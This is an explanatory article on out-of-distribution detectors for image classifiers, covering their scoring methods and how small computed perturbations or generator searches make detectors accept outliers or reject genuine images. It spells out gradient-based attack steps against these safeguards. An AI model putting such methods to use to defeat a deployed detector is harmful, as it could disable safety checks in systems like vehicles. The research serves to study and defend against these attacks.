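# Adversarial attacks on out-of-distribution detectors, and defences against them

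## What is an out-of-distribution detector, and what does it mean to fool one?

An out-of-distribution (OOD) detector is a safeguard for a machine-learning classifier. The classifier assigns every input to one of a fixed list of classes, and the detector flags inputs that belong to none of them, such as a mailbox in front of a camera system whose classes are all traffic signs. A flagged input can go to a human, or the system can fall back on a cautious default. An adversarial attack fools the detector by making small, computed changes to an OOD input so that the detector doesn't flag it. Most research on these attacks and defences against them concerns image classifiers.

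The need for a detector comes from the way classifiers produce their output. For an input $x$, a neural network with K classes computes K real numbers, the logits $f_1(x),\ldots,f_K(x)$, and the softmax function turns them into probabilities:

$$p_k(x) = \frac{e^{f_k(x)}}{e^{f_1(x)} + e^{f_2(x)} + \cdots + e^{f_K(x)}}$$

These add up to one whatever $x$ is. No probability is reserved for "none of these", so a network with ten classes returns one of the ten even for a photograph of an apple or random static. The largest probability, called the confidence, cannot fall below 1/K, and it equals 1/K only when all the logits are equal, which seldom happens. Softmax exponentiates the logits, so a modest lead in one logit produces a high confidence. With ten classes, if one logit is five units above the other nine and those nine are equal, the confidence is already 94%. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016),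 in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, fed Gaussian noise to a classifier of handwritten digits and got an average confidence of 91%.

An out-of-distribution detector gives each input $x$ a score $S(x)$, which is higher for inputs that resemble the training data. It accepts $x$ if $S(x) \ge \lambda$ and refuses it otherwise. The threshold λ is usually set so that the detector accepts 95% of in-distribution inputs. *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors* (Sun, Ming and colleagues, 2022) uses this method. It requires no outliers, and it fixes the false alarm rate at 5% of in-distribution inputs. Researchers report the percentage of outliers accepted at this threshold as FPR95, where lower is better. They also commonly report the AUC, the chance (in percent) that a random in-distribution input scores higher than a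 random outlier. Guessing gives an AUC of 50.

Whether an input is an outlier depends on the classifier's classes. *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023), a widely used benchmark, treats an input as OOD if its true label is not one of those classes. An apple is OOD for a classifier of animals and vehicles, but a blurred dog is still a dog and should pass. The paper also gives a probabilistic definition, which covers noise as well. A distribution is OOD if some regions contain as large a share of it as one likes and almost none of the training distribution.

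### The test images, near and far

A handful of image collections recur in nearly all of the experiments.

- CIFAR-10: 60,000 colour photographs of 32 by 32 pixels in ten classes, from airplane and bird to truck. It is the most common training set in this field.
- CIFAR-100: the same format and size, with 100 different classes in 20 groups.
- SVHN: street-view pictures of house numbers, also 32 by 32 pixels, with the ten digits as classes.
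- LSUN: photographs of ten kinds of scene, classrooms among them, which experimenters crop or shrink to 32 by 32.
- ImageNet: the large-scale case. The usual version has about 1.2 million training photographs in 1,000 classes; Tiny ImageNet is a 200-class subset at low resolution.

CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 share no class, as *No True State-of-the-Art?* (2021) notes, but some of their classes are similar. For example, CIFAR-10 has automobiles and trucks, and CIFAR-100 has pickup trucks. CIFAR-100 is therefore a near outlier set for a CIFAR-10 classifier. Its images are also small photographs of single objects, but the objects are different. House numbers, surface textures and landscapes are far outliers, which Zhang and colleagues expect to be easier to detect because they differ from the training images in both meaning and low-level statistics. ImageNet's thousand classes cover so much that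 meaning can't separate near outliers from far ones, so the benchmark sorts ImageNet's outlier sets by how badly detectors do on them. The division into near and far is still in use, for instance in *Exploiting Local Flatness for Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026).

Inputs far from the training data are not always easy to detect. Gaussian noise looks nothing like the images in CIFAR-100, but *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (Liang, Li and Srikant, 2017) reports that one CIFAR-100 network assigned the noise such high confidence that a 95% threshold let 99.2% of the noise images through.

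### Five ways to score an input

The simplest score is the confidence itself, or maximum softmax probability:

$$S_{\text{MSP}}(x) = \max_k p_k(x)$$

Hendrycks and Gimpel proposed a classifier's confidence, meaning its highest softmax probability, as a baseline score for detecting out-of-distribution inputs. A threshold on this score can work even when the confidence is badly wrong as a probability of being right, as long as real inputs tend to score higher. A digit classifier might give noise a confidence of 91%, for example, but real digits tend to get more. In their digit experiment, the AUC for separating digits from Gaussian noise was 90%.

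ODIN, the method of Liang and colleagues, widens the gap with two adjustments. It divides the logits by a temperature T before the softmax, which gives flatter probabilities $p_k(x;T)$, and it nudges the input in the direction that raises the confidence:

$$\tilde{x} = x + \eta\,\text{sign}\big(\nabla_x \log \max_k p_k(x;T)\big), \qquad S_{\text{ODIN}}(x) = \max_k p_k(\tilde{x};T)$$

The nudge is applied to every input. It helps because it tends to raise the scores of in-distribution images more than those of outliers. On one CIFAR-10 network, with T = 1000 and η = 0.0012, FPR95 against cropped Tiny ImageNet pictures fell from 34.7% to 4.3%. The experimenters had tuned both settings on 1,000 held-out images from each outlier set, which a deployed detector does not have, although they report that the choice of tuning outliers mattered little.

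The energy score replaces the largest probability with a smooth version of the largest logit:

$$S_{\text{energy}}(x) = T \log \sum_{k=1}^{K} e^{f_k(x)/T}$$

The energy score gets its name because it is the negative of what physicists would call the free energy. With T = 1, the logarithm of the confidence equals the largest logit minus this score. Adding ten to every logit leaves the confidence unchanged but raises the energy score by ten. Softmax therefore discards the overall size of the logits, which is informative. *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection* (Liu, Owens and colleagues, 2020) gives an example in which a CIFAR-10 network assigns confidence 1.0 to a CIFAR-10 picture and 0.99 to a picture of a house number, while the energy scores are 11.19 and 7.11. Replacing confidence with the energy score reduced the average FPR95 over six outlier sets from 51.0% to 33.0%, but the average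 AUC rose by only about one point, and the AUC on house numbers fell slightly. Energy is still a standard part of detectors. *TriScore* (2026) keeps the formula but first subtracts each class's average logit, on the grounds that some classes get larger logits for reasons unrelated to the input.

The other two scores work on features, the activations $h(x)$ in the last layer before the logits. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, treat the features of each class as a Gaussian cloud with its own mean $\mu_c$ and a covariance $\Sigma$ common to all classes. The score is minus the squared Mahalanobis distance to the nearest cloud, a distance that counts for less in directions where the features vary a lot anyway:

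$$S_{\text{Maha}}(x) = \max_c \, -\,(h(x)-\mu_c)^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}(h(x)-\mu_c)$$

Their full method also nudges the input, much as ODIN does, and takes a weighted sum of such scores over several layers. For a CIFAR-10 network tested on images of house numbers, these additions cut the share wrongly accepted at the 95% threshold from 45.5% to 3.6%.

The Gaussian assumption is doubtful, and Sun and colleagues found that the features of their own network failed a test of normality. Their score makes no assumption about shape. It scales each feature vector to length one, $z = h(x)/\lVert h(x)\rVert_2$, and measures the distance to the k-th nearest training example:

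$$S_{\text{KNN}}(x) = -\lVert z - z_{(k)} \rVert_2$$

with k = 50 for CIFAR-10. They also ran all five scores on CIFAR-10 classifiers with the same architecture and standard training, which allows a rough comparison. The table gives FPR95 in percent. iSUN and Places365 are scene photographs, and Textures consists of surface patterns.

| Score | SVHN | LSUN | iSUN | Textures | Places365 | Average |
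|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 59.7 | 45.2 | 54.6 | 66.5 | 62.5 | 57.7 |
| ODIN | 53.8 | 10.9 | 28.4 | 55.6 | 43.4 | 38.4 |
| Energy | 54.4 | 10.2 | 27.5 | 55.2 | 42.8 | 38.0 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 9.2 | 67.7 | 6.0 | 23.2 | 83.5 | 37.9 |
| Nearest neighbours | 28.0 | 18.5 | 24.7 | 26.7 | 47.8 | 29.2 |

The nearest-neighbour score does best on average in the table, but its inventors ran the comparison. The Mahalanobis score is excellent on house numbers but worse than the baseline on Places365. Zhang and colleagues, who compared nearly 40 methods, also found that no method was best on every dataset. All of these results are for ordinary outliers, which nobody has altered to fool the detector.

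### Outlier exposure

All five scores are post-hoc: they take a trained classifier as it is. One can instead train the classifier to give low confidence on outliers. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2018), in *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*, add a second term to the usual training loss:

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim \text{in}}\big[-\log p_y(x)\big] \;+\; \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{x'\sim \text{out}}\Big[-\tfrac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\log p_k(x')\Big]$$

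Here λ is a weight, not the threshold. The first term rewards a high probability for the right class. The second is the cross-entropy between the uniform distribution and the classifier's output on a training outlier $x'$, which is smallest when all K probabilities equal 1/K. The training outliers for the CIFAR classifiers came from 80 Million Tiny Images, a collection scraped from the web, after removing the images that also appear in CIFAR. With λ = 0.5 and ten more passes through the training data, the average AUC of the confidence score rose from 89.3 to 97.8 for CIFAR-10 and from 73.1 to 87.9 for CIFAR-100.

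The effect carries over to kinds of outlier that were absent from training. A house-number classifier trained with only natural photographs as outliers could also flag emojis. The training outliers must be varied, though. When the experimenters used noise-distorted images instead, the network memorised the noise pattern and detected new outliers no better than before. Near outliers also remain harder to detect. In *Certifiably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data* (Bitterwolf, Meinke and Hein, 2020), an outlier-exposed CIFAR-10 classifier reached an AUC of 98.9 against LSUN classrooms and 97.6 against house numbers, but 92.4 against CIFAR-100.

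### Changing the input to change the verdict

Fooling a detector means altering an input so slightly that its content stays the same but the detector's verdict flips. In the better-known adversarial example, an altered picture of a cat gets the label of another class. An outlier has no right label, so an attack on a detector targets its score instead. *Robust Out-of-distribution Detection for Neural Networks* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2020) describes attacks in both directions. An attacker can raise the score of a mailbox so that it passes the detector and reaches the classifier, which may report a stop sign, or lower the score of a real stop sign so that the system rejects it.

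A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels is a list of 3,072 numbers between 0 and 1, and the attacker adds a small change δ to that list. The perturbation ball of radius ε contains every image with a δ of size at most ε. In the l-infinity norm, the size of δ is its largest single entry, so every value may change by up to ε. A radius of 0.01 is 2.55 grey levels out of 255, which is hardly visible. A radius of 8/255 is 8 grey levels, or about 0.03. The l2 norm measures the straight-line length $\sqrt{\sum_i \delta_i^2}$, so it limits the total change. Changing all 3,072 values by 0.01 gives an l2 length of 0.55. Under the same l2 limit, an attacker could instead change a single value by 0.55, more than half its range.

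Somewhere in the ball lies the image with the highest score. Trying them all is hopeless, so attackers use projected gradient descent (PGD). It starts from a random δ inside the ball, computes the gradient of the score with respect to the pixels, takes a small step α that raises the score, and pulls the result back into the ball if it has left:

$$\delta \leftarrow \Pi_{\varepsilon}\big(\delta + \alpha\,\text{sign}(\nabla_x S(x+\delta))\big)$$

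For the l-infinity ball, the projection Π clips each entry of the perturbation to between −ε and ε, and each pixel of the resulting image to between 0 and 1. The loop then repeats, ten times in a quick attack and hundreds of times in a thorough one. ODIN perturbs every image in the same way, but only once and without the projection. The attack can also target scores other than confidence. Chen and colleagues use one version against softmax scores and another against the Mahalanobis detector, where the gradient is taken through the weighted sum over layers.

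In 2015, before any of these detectors existed, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune published images that people cannot recognise but that networks label with high confidence. Liang and colleagues cited this result among their reasons for building ODIN.

Bitterwolf and colleagues gave several CIFAR-10 classifiers a photograph of a chimpanzee from CIFAR-100. CIFAR-10 has no class for apes. A normally trained network was overconfident on the unaltered photograph, while an outlier-exposed network gave it low confidence, so a detector based on the latter could have rejected it. They then searched the l-infinity ball of radius 0.01 around the photograph for the image with the highest confidence. The result still looks like the same chimpanzee, but the outlier-exposed network assigns it to one of its ten classes with high confidence. On CIFAR-100 test images, the same kind of search lowered that network's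 AUC from 92.4 to 11.0, meaning that an altered outlier received higher confidence than a genuine CIFAR-10 image about nine times in ten. They proved that their own network, GOOD, gives every image in the ball around the chimpanzee a confidence below 22.7%, where the minimum possible is 10%. Most detectors come with no such proof, and *A Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection Framework via Synergistic Smoothing* (Stoica, Hekal and Lomuscio, 2026) still describes the state of the art as highly susceptible to attack.

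## What may the attacker change, and how is success measured?

In the chimpanzee experiment, AUC fell from 92.4 to 11.0 under an attacker who altered only outliers and changed no pixel by more than 0.01. The drop might have been larger with a stronger attacker and much smaller with a weaker one. Security researchers use the term "threat model" for a description of what the attacker may alter, by how much, what the attacker knows about the system, and what the attacker is trying to achieve. The main papers on robust detection use different threat models, so their results are seldom directly comparable.

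### Outliers, familiar inputs, or both

Chen and colleagues, whose training method ALOE is meant to withstand attacks on both kinds of input, write the error of a detector with threshold λ as

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim \text{in}}\Big[\max_{\delta}\,\mathbf{1}[S(x+\delta)<\lambda]\Big] \;+\; \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_{z\sim \text{out}}\Big[\max_{\delta}\,\mathbf{1}[S(z+\delta)\ge\lambda]\Big]$$

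where **1** equals one if the condition in brackets holds and zero otherwise, and δ ranges over the perturbation ball. The first term covers the in-distribution inputs that an attacker can get refused, and the second covers the outliers that an attacker can get accepted. The equal weights assume that both kinds of input are equally common. With δ fixed at zero in the first term, the formula describes an attacker who perturbs outliers only.

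An attacker can make a detector flag an in-distribution image as out-of-distribution, or accept an out-of-distribution image as in-distribution. Fort (2022), in *Adversarial vulnerability of powerful near out-of-distribution detection*, did both with small targeted perturbations, using CIFAR-100 as the in-distribution set and either CIFAR-10 or house numbers as outliers. Researchers disagree about whether a detector should accept a perturbed in-distribution image.

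Meinke, Bitterwolf and Hein (2021), in *Provably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data (Almost) for Free*, defend only against perturbed outliers. An outlier is far from every class in meaning, so an imperceptible change should never make the detector treat it as familiar. They think the right response to a perturbed familiar image depends on the perturbation. If it resembles camera noise, the detector should accept the image, but other perturbations may make the image so atypical that rejecting it is better. They also leave familiar images undefended because training a classifier to withstand perturbed ones lowers its accuracy on unperturbed ones, which discourages people from using it.

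Chen and colleagues argue that a perturbation that leaves an image's content alone can't change whether the image belongs to a class. An altered stop sign is still a stop sign, and a car that rejects it may fail to stop. Azizmalayeri, Soltani Moakhar and colleagues (2022) agree in *Your Out-of-Distribution Detection Method is Not Robust!* They criticise earlier evaluations for, among other faults, not attacking familiar images, and they propose a detector, ATD, trained against perturbations of both familiar and unfamiliar images.

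Much of this dispute is about how to define an outlier. If outliers are defined by their true label, as in the OpenOOD benchmark, the altered stop sign is in-distribution, but if they are defined by their probability under the training distribution, a stop sign overlaid with a computed pattern may be improbable enough to count as one. No experiment can settle which definition is right, but the consequences of a refusal can guide the choice. Where a person reviews refused inputs soon enough, a needless refusal creates some extra work, and it may even prevent harm, because the perturbation could also have made the classifier choose a wrong label. In a moving car there is no time for review, and an attacker who can trigger refusals at will can disable the system, so the two-sided requirement is the right one.

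Defending a detector against perturbations of both familiar points and outliers is harder than defending against only one, because protection against one can weaken protection against the other. Azizmalayeri and colleagues show this with a small network that separates familiar points from outliers in a plane. Perturbing the familiar points during training widened the accepted region around them. Perturbing the outliers instead tightened that region wherever outliers lay nearby, which left less room for perturbed familiar points.

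### How far, and in which norm

Most of these papers use the l-infinity norm, but their radii differ by up to a factor of eight. Chen and colleagues allow 1/255, a single grey level, and run ten steps of PGD. Meinke and colleagues allow 0.01, as the chimpanzee experiment did. Azizmalayeri and colleagues go up to 8/255 and argue that people still can't see a change of that size in CIFAR-10 images. When they attacked both familiar images and outliers at 8/255, almost all earlier detectors did worse than guessing. Their result shows that claims of robustness at 1/255 don't extend to larger changes that are still hard to see, though it doesn't refute those claims at 1/255 itself. Robustness carries over only from larger radii to smaller ones, because the larger ball contains the smaller.

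A guarantee becomes much weaker when converted from one norm to another. For a CIFAR-sized image, an l2 ball needs a radius of about 1.74 to contain the l-infinity ball of radius 8/255. A guarantee for an l2 radius of 0.25 covers l-infinity changes only up to about 0.0045, just over one grey level per value.

### What the attacker knows and what the attack aims at

A white-box attacker knows the network's parameters and can compute gradients, while a black-box attacker can only submit inputs and see the scores. In *Evaluating Out-of-Distribution Detectors Through Adversarial Generation of Outliers*, Yoon, Choi and colleagues (2022) ran a black-box search of 20,000 steps in the l-infinity ball of radius 0.01. The search lowered an outlier-exposed CIFAR-10 network's AUC against house numbers from 99.7 to 56.6. Meinke and colleagues, who could use gradients, lowered another outlier-exposed network's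 AUC from 97.3 to 0.0 at the same radius. Yoon and colleagues expected their search to be weaker than a white-box attack, but the two networks also had different training outliers and architectures, so the attacker's knowledge may not explain the whole gap.

An attacker without access to the detector can also alter outliers to fool a different detector and hope they fool the target too. In experiments by Yoon and colleagues, this worked best between detectors with similar designs. An outlier-exposed network and CSI, a detector that uses features learned without labels, each recognised the outliers that fooled the other. Keeping a detector secret therefore offers some protection, but less if its design is common.

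It matters as much whether the attack targets the classifier or the detector. A survey, *Out-of-Distribution Data* (2024), distinguishes adversarial examples aimed at the classifier from those meant to evade the detector. Lorenz, Fernandez and colleagues (2024), in *Deciphering the Definition of Adversarial Robustness for Post-hoc OOD Detectors*, tested 16 post-hoc detectors against attacks on the classifier. Such a test measures whether a detector flags tampered images, but not how well it withstands attacks designed to fool it. Azizmalayeri and colleagues found that attacks on the classifier are weak at fooling detectors, and they criticise several published defences for relying on them.

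When a detector relies on confidence scores, however, an attack that changes an outlier's predicted label can also fool the detector. *Better the Devil you Know* (2019) perturbed outliers towards a randomly chosen class for 100 steps of PGD. A high percentage of them evaded ODIN and a second confidence-based detector, because the network's confidence on them was at least as high as on in-distribution images. Confidence is the highest class probability, so it can never be lower than the probability of the class that the attacker is raising. A score based on distances between features isn't directly tied to one class probability in this way.

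Even an attack on the detector may not optimise the exact score that the detector uses. The Mahalanobis detector slightly perturbs each image before scoring it, and Chen and colleagues left this step out of their attack. Their PGD attack therefore optimises a slightly different function from the one that decides acceptance, and a better-matched attack might be more effective. Meinke and colleagues optimise the final score for every detector they test. An attack designed for a particular defence in this way is called adaptive.

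### Worst-case AUC and its two bounds

For an attacker who perturbs only outliers, the natural measure is the AUC after every outlier has received its most damaging perturbation. Meinke and colleagues define this worst-case AUC, here in percent, as

$$\text{WCAUC} = 100\cdot \Pr_{x\sim\text{in},\;z\sim\text{out}}\Big[\,S(x) > \max_{\lVert z'-z\rVert_\infty\le\varepsilon} S(z')\,\Big]$$

Each outlier $z$ has its own ball and its own maximum. Nobody can compute that maximum exactly for a network of useful size, but two other numbers enclose it. An attack produces an image $z_{\text{att}}$ inside the ball, whose score can't exceed the maximum. A proof, where one exists, supplies a number $\bar{S}(z)$ that no image in the ball can exceed:

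$$S(z_{\text{att}}) \;\le\; \max_{\lVert z'-z\rVert_\infty\le\varepsilon} S(z') \;\le\; \bar{S}(z)$$

A familiar input that scores above $\bar{S}(z)$ also scores above the true maximum, and one that scores above the true maximum also scores above $S(z_{\text{att}})$. The worst-case AUC is therefore at least the guaranteed AUC, which is computed from the proven bounds, and at most the adversarial AUC, which is computed from the attacked images.

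An example with four familiar inputs and four outliers shows this. The familiar inputs score 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6. The number in brackets after each outlier's score is how many familiar inputs score higher.

| | Clean score | Score after an attack | Proven upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outlier A | 0.5 (4) | 0.85 (1) | 0.95 (0) |
| Outlier B | 0.4 (4) | 0.75 (2) | 0.85 (1) |
| Outlier C | 0.3 (4) | 0.65 (3) | 0.75 (2) |
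| Outlier D | 0.2 (4) | 0.55 (4) | 0.65 (3) |
| Pairs in the right order | 16 of 16 | 10 of 16 | 6 of 16 |
| AUC | 100 | 62.5 | 37.5 |

The clean AUC is 100, and the worst-case AUC is between 37.5 and 62.5. Only a stronger attack or a tighter proof can narrow that range. If the attacker could also lower each familiar score by 0.2, to 0.7, 0.6, 0.5 and 0.4, only 3 of the 16 pairs would stay in the right order under attack, and the AUC would fall from 62.5 to 18.8. A two-sided result can therefore be much lower than a one-sided result for the same detector.

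If a detector has no proven bound on its confidence, the only known upper bound is 1, so its guaranteed AUC is 0, though it may do better in practice. An adversarial AUC, by contrast, can overstate robustness if the attack is weak. Networks trained to give constant low confidence on outliers are especially hard to attack because their gradients can be exactly zero. Meinke and colleagues therefore combined several attacks: a version of PGD with 500 iterations and five random restarts, another with 200 steps and momentum, and a black-box search with 5,000 queries. They also started from several points in the ball, including a version of the image with reduced contrast. The computation required limited them to at most 1,000 outliers per test set.

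The two bounds can be far apart. For a retrained version of GOOD, the network with a proven confidence limit from the chimpanzee experiment, Meinke and colleagues obtained a guaranteed AUC of 43.4 against house numbers and an adversarial AUC of 76.8. For their own detector, ProoD, the figures were 53.3 and 54.1, which locates the worst case at this radius to within 0.8 points. GOOD's wider gap could come from a loose proof, a weak attack or both, although Meinke and colleagues suspect that GOOD's confidence is harder for an attack to raise.

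### Why FPR95 is a harsher test

In the four-outlier example, keeping at least 95% of the familiar inputs means keeping all four of them, so the threshold is 0.6. No clean outlier reaches it, but three of the four do after the attack, which gives an FPR95 of 75%. All four proven bounds lie above 0.6, so the worst-case FPR95 could be 100%, even though the guaranteed AUC is 37.5.

This happens because the AUC rises with every familiar input that outscores an attacked outlier, including inputs with very high scores. The attacker only needs to get outliers past the threshold, which is deliberately low. Suppose an attack raised every outlier to a score that 90% of familiar inputs exceed. The AUC would still look good at 90, but the detector would accept every outlier.

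Chen and colleagues tested detectors on a traffic-sign classifier. Without an attack, the maximum softmax probability had an AUC of 98.5 and an FPR95 of 1.1%. After they perturbed both familiar images and outliers by at most 1/255, the AUC was still 73.3, but the FPR95 had risen to 97.6%. The Mahalanobis detector had an AUC of 70.5 under attack but accepted every outlier. Since a deployed detector needs a threshold, FPR95 is closer than AUC to what a user would experience. In the ProoD paper, Meinke and colleagues report that no method, including their own, could prove a non-trivial limit on the FPR95 under attack.

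### Attackers who leave the ball

A ball around a photograph contains only copies of that photograph with faint noise added. Yoon and colleagues object that such noise rarely occurs naturally and that the balls around a few thousand test images cover very little of the space of outliers. A detector could be robust within every one of these balls and still accept a house number in an unusual colour. They therefore search among plausible outliers for the ones that the detector scores as most in-distribution.

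Their attacker controls a short list of numbers $z$, from which a generator $g$ produces an image $g(z)$. They built three generators:

- Affine takes an existing outlier and rotates it by up to 45 degrees, shifts it by up to 10 pixels, rescales it and shears it.
- Colour takes an existing outlier and changes its brightness, contrast, saturation and hue.
- GAN produces entirely new images from 64 numbers. It is a StyleGAN2 network, a type of image generator, trained either on house numbers or on CelebA, a collection of photographs of celebrities' faces.

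The detection score has many local peaks over these spaces, so ordinary step-by-step optimisation tends to get stuck. Yoon and colleagues turn the search into a sampling problem. They define what they call an adversarial distribution, which gives more probability to the images that the detector scores highly. Its formula is

$$p(z) = \frac{1}{Z}\,e^{\,S(g(z))/T}$$

where Z makes the probabilities add up to one and the temperature T controls how strongly the distribution favours high scores. To draw from it they use the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm. From the current $z$ it proposes a small random change. If the score rises, the change stands. If the score falls by an amount $d$, the change stands with probability $e^{-d/T}$, so the search can cross a valley on its way to a higher peak. They ran 5,000 searches of 2,000 steps each, with T = 1, and kept the highest-scoring image from each. The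 method needs only the detector's scores, so it is a black-box attack.

The table shows the AUC, in percent, for six of the detectors, with CIFAR-10 as the familiar set and house numbers as outliers. "Pixel noise" is the black-box search in the ball of radius 0.01. ACET and ATOM are classifiers trained on perturbed outliers, and ATOM also selects the most informative outliers.

| Detector | Clean | Pixel noise | Affine | Colour | GAN |
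|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outlier exposure | 99.7 | 56.6 | 75.1 | 95.3 | 62.0 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 99.3 | 58.1 | 74.7 | 48.4 | 16.9 |
| GOOD | 94.3 | 71.4 | 56.5 | 66.4 | 51.5 |
| ACET | 96.6 | 90.5 | 75.3 | 86.8 | 42.5 |
| ATOM | 99.6 | 99.2 | 90.8 | 97.4 | 61.6 |
| CSI | 99.8 | 63.0 | 94.0 | 99.2 | 89.3 |

Resistance to pixel noise did not predict resistance to the other changes. ACET did well against pixel noise, but its AUC fell to 75.3 when the attacker could rotate and shift the house numbers, and to 42.5 under the GAN search. CSI did poorly against pixel noise but well against the other changes to house numbers. Yoon and colleagues suggest that it coped with rotation and colour because its training uses similar transformations. With CelebA faces as the outliers, though, its AUC under the GAN search was only 48.4.

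The searches also exposed specific weaknesses. The Mahalanobis detector readily accepted images tinted pink or cyan, and ACET accepted generated faces with a certain expression. An average over a fixed test set can easily hide such weaknesses.

Yoon and colleagues also report the rank of the single worst outlier found, which is the number of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images that the detector scores as more familiar than that outlier. A perfect detector would get 10,000. For the outlier-exposed network, the rank was 5,636 among ordinary house numbers and 1,774 among generated ones. A threshold strict enough to reject that generated image would also reject about 82% of genuine CIFAR-10 images. For CSI the rank fell only from 8,208 to 6,866, while three of the detectors that had looked strong on clean house numbers fell to zero. The worst case therefore does separate the detectors when the search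 is limited to images a generator can produce, although Meinke and colleagues had dismissed a worst case over all outliers as uninformative because one confidently accepted image pushes it close to zero.

These results depend on the generator. The search sometimes made StyleGAN2 produce images that looked like noise instead of house numbers or faces. Yoon and colleagues kept these images because they were also clearly out-of-distribution, but they are weak evidence of how a detector handles plausible outliers. Searching with a generator trained on house numbers also doesn't test how a detector treats medical scans. Because each search stops after a finite number of steps, the resulting AUC is again only an upper bound on the worst-case AUC within the generator's range.

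## How easily do small perturbations defeat detectors built on a trained classifier?

A post-hoc detector computes its score from the logits or features of a network trained only to classify. Every step from pixels to score is differentiable, so an attacker who has the network can calculate how the score responds to each pixel. PGD uses these gradients to find a small perturbation that shifts the score.

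### Raising the softmax confidence

Suppose the detector scores an input by its confidence. The attacker has a photograph of a house number, a radius ε, and a class c, say "truck", that the CIFAR-10 classifier should report. The objective is the logarithm of that class's probability:

$$\log p_c(x+\delta) = f_c(x+\delta) - \log\sum_{k=1}^{K} e^{f_k(x+\delta)}$$

The confidence is never lower than $p_c$, so raising $p_c$ far enough carries the image past the threshold. The gradient with respect to the pixels is

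$$\nabla_x \log p_c = \sum_{k=1}^{K} p_k\,\big(\nabla_x f_c - \nabla_x f_k\big)$$

Each term is the direction that raises the truck logit relative to one rival class, weighted by that class's current probability, so most of the weight falls on the most probable rival.

The gradient has one entry per pixel value, and the attacker uses only its sign. With ε = 0.01 and a step of 0.002, a value of 0.500 with a positive gradient moves to 0.502, and after five such steps it reaches 0.510, the edge of the ball. If the gradient has the same sign at the sixth step, the value moves to 0.512 and the projection returns it to 0.510. Values with a negative gradient move down instead. The attacker recomputes the gradient after every step because the network responds differently to the changed image. The attack stops when the confidence passes the threshold λ or the steps run out.

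An attacker can use any class to get past the detector. They can target whichever class currently scores highest, choose one in advance, or run the attack once for each class and keep the best result.

### Why a change of 0.01 is enough

A linear calculation shows how such small changes add up. Suppose the truck logit were a weighted sum of the 3,072 pixel values, with weights $w_i$. Changing the values by $\delta_i$ changes the logit by $\sum_i w_i\delta_i$. The best choice within the ball is $\delta_i = \varepsilon\,\text{sign}(w_i)$, which makes every term positive. If the weights have a mean absolute size of 0.1 and ε = 0.01, the logit rises by

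$$\varepsilon\sum_{i=1}^{3072}|w_i| = 0.01 \times 3072 \times 0.1 \approx 3.07$$

If all ten logits start equal, the confidence is 10%. Raising one logit by 3.07 while the other nine stay fixed increases the confidence to $e^{3.07}/(e^{3.07}+9)$, or about 71%. Doubling the radius gives 98%, and a radius of 8/255 gives 99.9%. The weight of 0.1 is assumed for illustration, not measured from a real network.

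Random noise of the same size has almost no effect on the logit. If every weight is 0.1 or −0.1 and the sign of each change is random, the terms mostly cancel, and the logit typically moves by about 0.06, about 55 times less than under attack. A detector can therefore look stable when tested with random noise and still fail at once under attack.

Many real networks are piecewise linear rather than linear throughout. Meinke and colleagues note that a network built from ReLU units, which pass on positive values and replace negative ones with zero, divides the input space into finitely many regions and is exactly linear, up to a constant, within each. The calculation holds inside one region, so PGD recomputes the gradient because its steps may cross into others.

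### Pulling features towards a class

The Mahalanobis detector ignores the logits and measures how far an image's features $h(x)$ lie from the nearest class mean $\mu_c$. The attacker changes the objective and keeps the rest of the loop. The gradient of the score is

$$\nabla_x S_{\text{Maha}}(x) = -2\,J(x)^{\top}\,\Sigma^{-1}\big(h(x)-\mu_c\big)$$

where $J(x)$ is the matrix of derivatives of the features with respect to the pixels. Reading from the right, the attacker finds the nearest class mean, takes the difference between it and the image's features, and multiplies by $\Sigma^{-1}$, which enlarges the difference in directions where training features vary little. Backpropagation then converts the result into a direction for the pixels. The sign step and the clipping follow as before, and the attacker checks again which mean is nearest.

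Fort ran nearly this attack on a large vision transformer, a type of image network, trained first on a much larger photograph collection and then on CIFAR-100. The attack took 30 sign steps of 0.0003 on each image, without projection, while recording the score and the size of the change. Fort then read off the score at the desired radius. In one example, the squared distance of a CIFAR-10 airplane fell from about 2,800 to about 600. Ordinary CIFAR-100 images lie around 1,000, so the altered airplane scored as more typical of the training data than most CIFAR-100 images.

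### Confidence scores and their successors

*Better the Devil you Know* attacked ODIN, running on a CIFAR-10 network, by pushing outliers towards randomly chosen classes. ODIN caught more than 78% of every kind of unaltered outlier. The paper also tested a "confidence-calibrated" classifier, which learns to give near-uniform probabilities on synthetic outliers from an image generator. The table gives the percentage of attacked outliers each detector accepted, with the threshold set to accept 95% of CIFAR-10 images.

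| Starting images | ODIN, 8/255 | ODIN, 16/255 | Calibrated, 8/255 | Calibrated, 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 68.8 | 97.4 | 46.4 | 47.5 |
| VOC12 (everyday photographs) | 74.4 | 97.4 | 47.1 | 47.2 |
| Photographs from the internet | 81.6 | 98.7 | 42.5 | 45.4 |
| Handwritten digits | 72.6 | 99.8 | 4.6 | 5.2 |
| Gaussian noise | 0 | 4.2 | 20.9 | 21.9 |

Attacks on the calibrated classifier seem to succeed only around 47% of the time, and doubling the radius hardly changes that. Even an attack with no limit on the perturbation did not come close to 100%. Such an attacker could replace the outlier with a genuine CIFAR-10 image, which the detector accepts 95% of the time, so the attack must have missed inputs that would have worked. *Better the Devil you Know* suggests that uninformative gradients may be the cause. The figures for this detector are therefore a lower bound on the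 damage an attacker can do, and the true damage is probably greater.

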